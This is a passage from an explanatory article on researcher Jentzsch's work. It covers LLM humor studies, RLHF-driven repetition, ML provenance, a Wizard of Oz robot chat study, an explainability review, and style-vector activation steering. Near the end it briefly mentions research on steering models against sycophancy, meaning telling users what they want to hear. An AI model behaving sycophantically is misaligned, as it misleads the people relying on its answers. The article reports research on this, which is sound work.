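| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 |
| People, fewest votes | 1.23 |

The raters also scored five more specific qualities. Of these, the models came closest to the top-voted human answers in relevance to the topic and fell furthest behind in relatability. All three models date from spring 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Funniness ratings are noisy. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, and all three agreed on the funnier joke in only 32% of pairs. If ties weren't allowed, random choices would produce full agreement 25% of the time.

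### Do newer models get the joke?

Tests of humor understanding have also moved beyond 25 famous puns. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) covers 600 jokes, from simple puns to jokes that depend on knowing the news, and 4,800 explanations by eight models. Small models did worse than large ones, perhaps because they missed cultural references. The survey *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025) reports that puns that depend on sound remained a common problem, so ChatGPT's success with "two-tired" looks more like familiarity with a well-known joke. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) tested explanations of cartoon captions and found that training in scientific reasoning also improved performance on humor, while letting a model think for longer had mixed results.

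*JEST* (2026), by Toplyn and Amir, is the closest successor to the detection experiment. Professional joke writers and OpenAI models rated the same 80 short texts from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). The researchers measured agreement between the writers and the models with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.1 reached 0.74, which counts as substantial, and the small GPT-5-nano only 0.29. The texts meant to be unfunny were ordinary remarks written by ChatGPT, so a model could earn much of its score by telling jokes from non-jokes. The result still suggests progress, because GPT-3.5 had trouble making that distinction in 2023, at least when the non-jokes looked like jokes.

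### Why chatbots repeat themselves

Jentzsch and Kersting guessed that ChatGPT had memorized the jokes it told most often during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Later research suggests that this stage is a likely cause, though for a slightly different reason. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that raters tend to favor text the model was already likely to produce before this training, even among equally correct replies. Raters would then prefer a familiar joke to a fresh one, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove that preference.

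The effect can be large. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an experiment in which, after such training, 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness received answers that all meant the same thing. That may be desirable for a factual question, but not for a joke. The paper also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data, which they could do because the data were open. Jentzsch and Kersting had no access to ChatGPT's training data, and the origin of its 25 jokes remains unconfirmed.

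Part of the remedy is to change the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several jokes at once, each with an estimated probability, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Another approach is to have the model write in the voices of many different characters. In *Persona Generators* (2026), this produced a wider range of jokes, while ordinary prompts still led to the same few themes. Two of the most common themes, atoms and skeletons, were already among ChatGPT's 25 jokes in 2023.

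## What has she worked on at the German Aerospace Center?

Jentzsch's training in both psychology and computer science is useful to an aerospace center. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) explain in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* that DLR wants to develop an AI pilot and an AI co-controller for air traffic. People will have to work with these systems under time pressure, and mistakes can be fatal. A controller who doesn't understand a recommendation may reject good advice or follow bad advice.

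At DLR, Jentzsch has worked on projects to make AI systems understandable to the people who build and use them, and on others to control the style of the text that language models generate.

### Recording how a model was made

In a four-page position paper, *Don't Forget Your Roots!*, Jentzsch and her then DLR colleague Nico Hochgeschwender (2019) propose recording a machine learning model's provenance, meaning where its data came from and what decisions its developers made. Software engineers already have methods for keeping such records. Many methods for explaining a model start from the finished product, for example by highlighting the part of a picture that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. Jentzsch and Hochgeschwender argue that this neglects how the model came about.

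Suppose a model mistakes snow for clouds. Highlighting would show which part of the image led to the mistake, while a provenance record might show that the developers had left out all images taken in winter. The record can't replace the other methods, because it rarely explains a particular answer, but it can reveal causes that nobody could find in the finished model. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment, though its authors had taken first steps toward putting it into practice.

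They then asked developers how they actually work. For *A qualitative study of Machine Learning practices and engineering challenges*, Jentzsch and Hochgeschwender (2021) interviewed five researchers at DLR's Earth Observation Center who apply machine learning to data from satellites and research aircraft. The four men and one woman were between 24 and 31 years old. Each answered about 30 questions in roughly an hour and also sketched their own workflow on a blank sheet of paper while thinking aloud. They described three main engineering problems:

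- Updates to software or hardware can break a system whose parts have to match exactly, and moving code from one framework to another takes a lot of work.
- Experiments are hard to keep track of. One researcher described ending up with perhaps 50 and having to work out what had changed in each.
- Developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. They mostly rely on intuition or copy values from earlier papers.

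Provenance records would help most with keeping track of experiments. The interviewees described a tool that would show which part of the data an experiment had used and how that experiment differed from another, but they doubted that anyone could build it. The authors were more optimistic, noting that other researchers had already proposed tools to support machine learning developers.

Three of the five people, who had all been there for at least three years, sketched tidy, general diagrams like those in textbooks. The other two, who had joined less than six months earlier, described their current tasks in more realistic detail. Jentzsch and Hochgeschwender suggest that researchers' work stays just as messy over time, but they learn to present it neatly. Five people are too few to establish this, because the two realistic sketches would come from the two newcomers one time in ten by chance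 alone. The study was a trial run for a larger survey, which does not appear in her dblp entry.

### Asking a robot what it can do

Users need explanations too, and they may not ask for them clearly. In *Conversational Interfaces for Explainable AI*, Jentzsch, Höhn and Hochgeschwender (2019) had seven computer scientists chat on WhatsApp with what they believed to be Pepper, a service robot in their lab. A hidden person typed the answers, a setup researchers call a Wizard of Oz experiment. The participants had 15 to 20 minutes to find out what the robot could do, which was to welcome people, patrol the building and escort visitors.

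By the authors' count, only one of the seven participants directly asked what the robot could do, though the paper's illustration of a chat shows what looks like a second case. Most hinted at the question or asked about specific abilities, and some just chatted. Of their 96 questions, only 17 were about the robot's capabilities in general. Once the robot had listed its three tasks, users stopped asking about details such as how it moved. The authors conclude that an overview like this works as a main menu and limits the range of questions a chatbot has to understand.

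Some participants also tried to use the robot to spy. One asked whether a certain person was in his office and requested a photo of the room. Others wanted details of the building's security system or asked the robot to open doors. A robot that freely reports what it perceives would be a risk to people who never agreed to talk to it.

The experiment's setup may partly explain why the questions were vague. The hidden person opened with "How can I help?", which invites a request for a service, and had instructions not to volunteer information. People have also had years of practice with chatbots since 2019. The privacy problem remains more relevant, because a more capable assistant usually has access to more information.

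### What controllers and other users need to know

The 2023 explainability paper is a review of earlier research by staff from three DLR institutes. The team found 521 records and analyzed 48 publications in detail, dating from 1980 to 2022. (The abstract mentions 236 articles, a number that the description of the method doesn't explain.)

Theis and colleagues conclude that existing explanation methods mainly suit developers, who want to know how a model works internally. Most other users want to know why it produced a particular result. Experts such as air traffic controllers and doctors want the reasons explained in terms of their own profession. A doctor, for example, may want to know how relevant a result is for different groups of patients.

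According to the review, good explanations are short and compare the result with alternatives. In safety-critical work, they should come when the user isn't busy. Telling people in advance about a system's limits and possible failures can make them more willing to accept it.

These requirements are sensible, but the studies behind them covered very different systems and users, and the team had not yet tested them on controllers. It was holding a workshop with nine controllers at the time. One finding in the review is that explaining causes to people who already know a field can make them less confident and their decisions less accurate. The evidence on whether explanations increase trust is inconclusive, according to the review. The team's search for studies ended in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the review can't show what people need from today's chatbots.

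### How style vectors work

Users also differ in the tone they prefer. In *AI Assistants for Spaceflight Procedures*, Bensch, Bensch and colleagues (2024), including Jentzsch, present CORE, a prototype that guides astronauts through checklists such as the one for resuscitation. They suggest using style vectors to switch its tone, because one astronaut may want only the next step and another may want a chatty assistant.

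Jentzsch was second author of *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen et al., 2024), which had introduced the technique earlier that year. A style vector is a list of numbers used to change a model's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute as it processes text. The method has three steps.

1. Give the model many texts in the chosen style, such as joyful ones, and record its activations. Do the same with texts in the other styles.
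2. Average the activations for each group and subtract: *v* = average for the chosen style - average for the other styles. The result, *v*, is the style vector. Each layer has its own.
3. While the model writes a reply, add the vector to its activations *a*: new *a* = *a* + λ*v*. The number λ sets the strength.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which average (2, 5) for joyful texts and (1, 3) for the others. The style vector is the difference, (1, 2). If the activations during a reply are (4, 1) and the strength is 0.5, adding half the style vector changes them to (4.5, 2). The study's model, a small 2023 chatbot called Alpaca-7B, has 4,096 numbers in each of 33 layers. The team changed only layers 18 to 20, where a simple classifier could tell positive from negative texts almost perfectly.

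Style vectors resemble the moral direction that the Darmstadt group found in BERT. The group mostly used that direction to measure text, whereas a style vector shifts the model along a direction while it generates text.

The styles came from three datasets: positive and negative restaurant reviews from Yelp, Reddit comments sorted into six emotions, and lines from Shakespeare with modern versions. For comparison, the researchers tried an older approach, which trains a separate vector for each sentence until the model reproduces that sentence. On the Yelp reviews, this took 150 hours and produced 470 usable vectors per layer. Recording activations took at most eight hours per dataset and covered every text. The recorded activations also steered the model better, partly because they came from many more examples. When the team used only the 89 emotion samples available to both methods, the recorded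 activations steered poorly too.

Konen and colleagues tested the style vectors on 50 factual prompts, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and 49 that leave room for opinion or feeling. They then scored the replies with programs that classify sentiment and emotion. The vectors clearly shifted the tone of the open-ended replies but barely affected the factual ones. When asked how to respond to a rude customer, the model apologized if the researchers steered it toward joy and wrote "I cannot allow you to speak to me in this manner" if they steered it toward anger.

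If the strength is too high, the text breaks down. One description of a fictional character turned into "sadly sadly sadly". A review of headphones grew more enthusiastic up to a strength of 1.2, but at 1.9 it was just the word "great" repeated. The paper presents this as steering toward negative sentiment, which must be a mistake. The limit depends on the prompt and the style, and the researchers found no general rule for it.

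Style vectors can also carry unwanted content. The positive Yelp vector turned an account of family life in 1980 into a description of delicious meals. Subtracting the negative reviews should have removed the food, since they are about restaurants too. Perhaps satisfied customers write more about the food and dissatisfied ones more about the service.

### Style vectors compared with prompts

Asking for a cheerful reply in the prompt is easier than using style vectors, but Konen and colleagues argue that the vectors allow finer control, because λ can take any value while a prompt offers only coarse steps such as "positive" and "very positive". A vector can also capture a style that is easier to show with examples than to describe.

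Their evidence for this advantage is limited. They compared the vectors with adding one sentence to the prompt, "Write the answer in a positive manner", and replaced "positive" for other styles. This hardly changed the sentiment of the replies but worked much better for emotions. They didn't test a series of prompts from "slightly sad" to "extremely sad", so their claim about finer control is plausible but unproven. Newer models also tend to follow instructions about style far better than Alpaca did, which probably makes the vectors less necessary.

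Unlike prompts, which work with any chatbot, style vectors require access to the model's activations, so they would not have worked in the first version of CORE, which used OpenAI's GPT-4. The planned second version could use them because it runs on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

### Did readers notice the style?

The 2024 study relied on automatic scores. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2025), on which Jentzsch was third author, used human judgments instead. The team recruited participants online, and the final sample was 190 native English speakers who had passed a short test of recognizing emotions in text.

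The researchers used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and derived the style vectors from about 54,000 Reddit comments. They steered replies to 19 prompts toward six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35. These strengths were lower than in 2024 because the team changed every layer instead of only three. Each participant read all 48 replies to one prompt and rated each reply for all six emotions and for comprehensibility, on scales from 0 to 7.

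These are the average ratings for the intended emotion:

| Intended emotion | No steering | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |

So readers noticed five of the six emotions. Steering toward surprise didn't work, and the rating for surprise fell from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at the highest strength. Readers also noticed emotions the researchers hadn't intended. At a strength of 0.25, texts steered toward anger scored 2.95 for anger and 2.57 for disgust.

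At a strength of 0.35, comprehensibility fell from 5.83 to 2.77 for disgust and from 5.91 to 4.10 for anger, but only slightly for joy and sadness. The paper recommends a strength of about 0.15, which left the texts nearly as clear as before, but most of the emotions were still faint at that level. For fear, 0.25 looks like a better compromise, with an intensity of 4.03 and a comprehensibility of 5.22.

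Two figures in the abstract are misleading. A sentence about moderate steering strengths gives an effect size of 0.616 for disgust (on a scale from 0 to 1), but that number measures how much the target emotion affected disgust ratings across all strengths. The effect size for strength itself was 0.291. The abstract also reports an average correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of quality, but the figure is for ratings of emotion. Each correlation compares only eight averages, one per strength, so any two curves that rise together will correlate strongly. For anger the correlation was 0.758, even though the automatic score never rose above about 0.2 out of 1.

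More seriously, the vectors changed facts as well as style, although Diallo and colleagues describe style as a filter that leaves the facts the same. In their unsteered account of a family in the 1980s, the father has an office job and the children wake up to bacon and toast. In the angry version, the children wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, and in the sad one, the father works long hours in a factory for little pay. Readers may have been rating sad events rather than a sad style. An assistant that altered an astronaut's checklist like this would be dangerous, although factual answers barely changed in the 2024 study.

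### Other work on steering

Turner and colleagues had already steered a model through its activations in 2023, by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, such as "hate" from "love". Konen and colleagues at DLR extended this from single pairs to whole collections of text. Rimsky and colleagues independently developed a similar method and applied it to factual accuracy and to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. By 2026, subtracting one average activation from another had become a common way to build steering vectors.

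Other researchers have since tried to control several traits at once, which is harder because the vectors can interfere with one another. Diallo and colleagues cite several studies, including *Steering off course* (2025) by Da Silva and colleagues, in which large changes to activations made text incoherent or repetitive. Diallo and colleagues tested only one family of models and single replies, so their results don't show whether a chosen tone would last through a long conversation.
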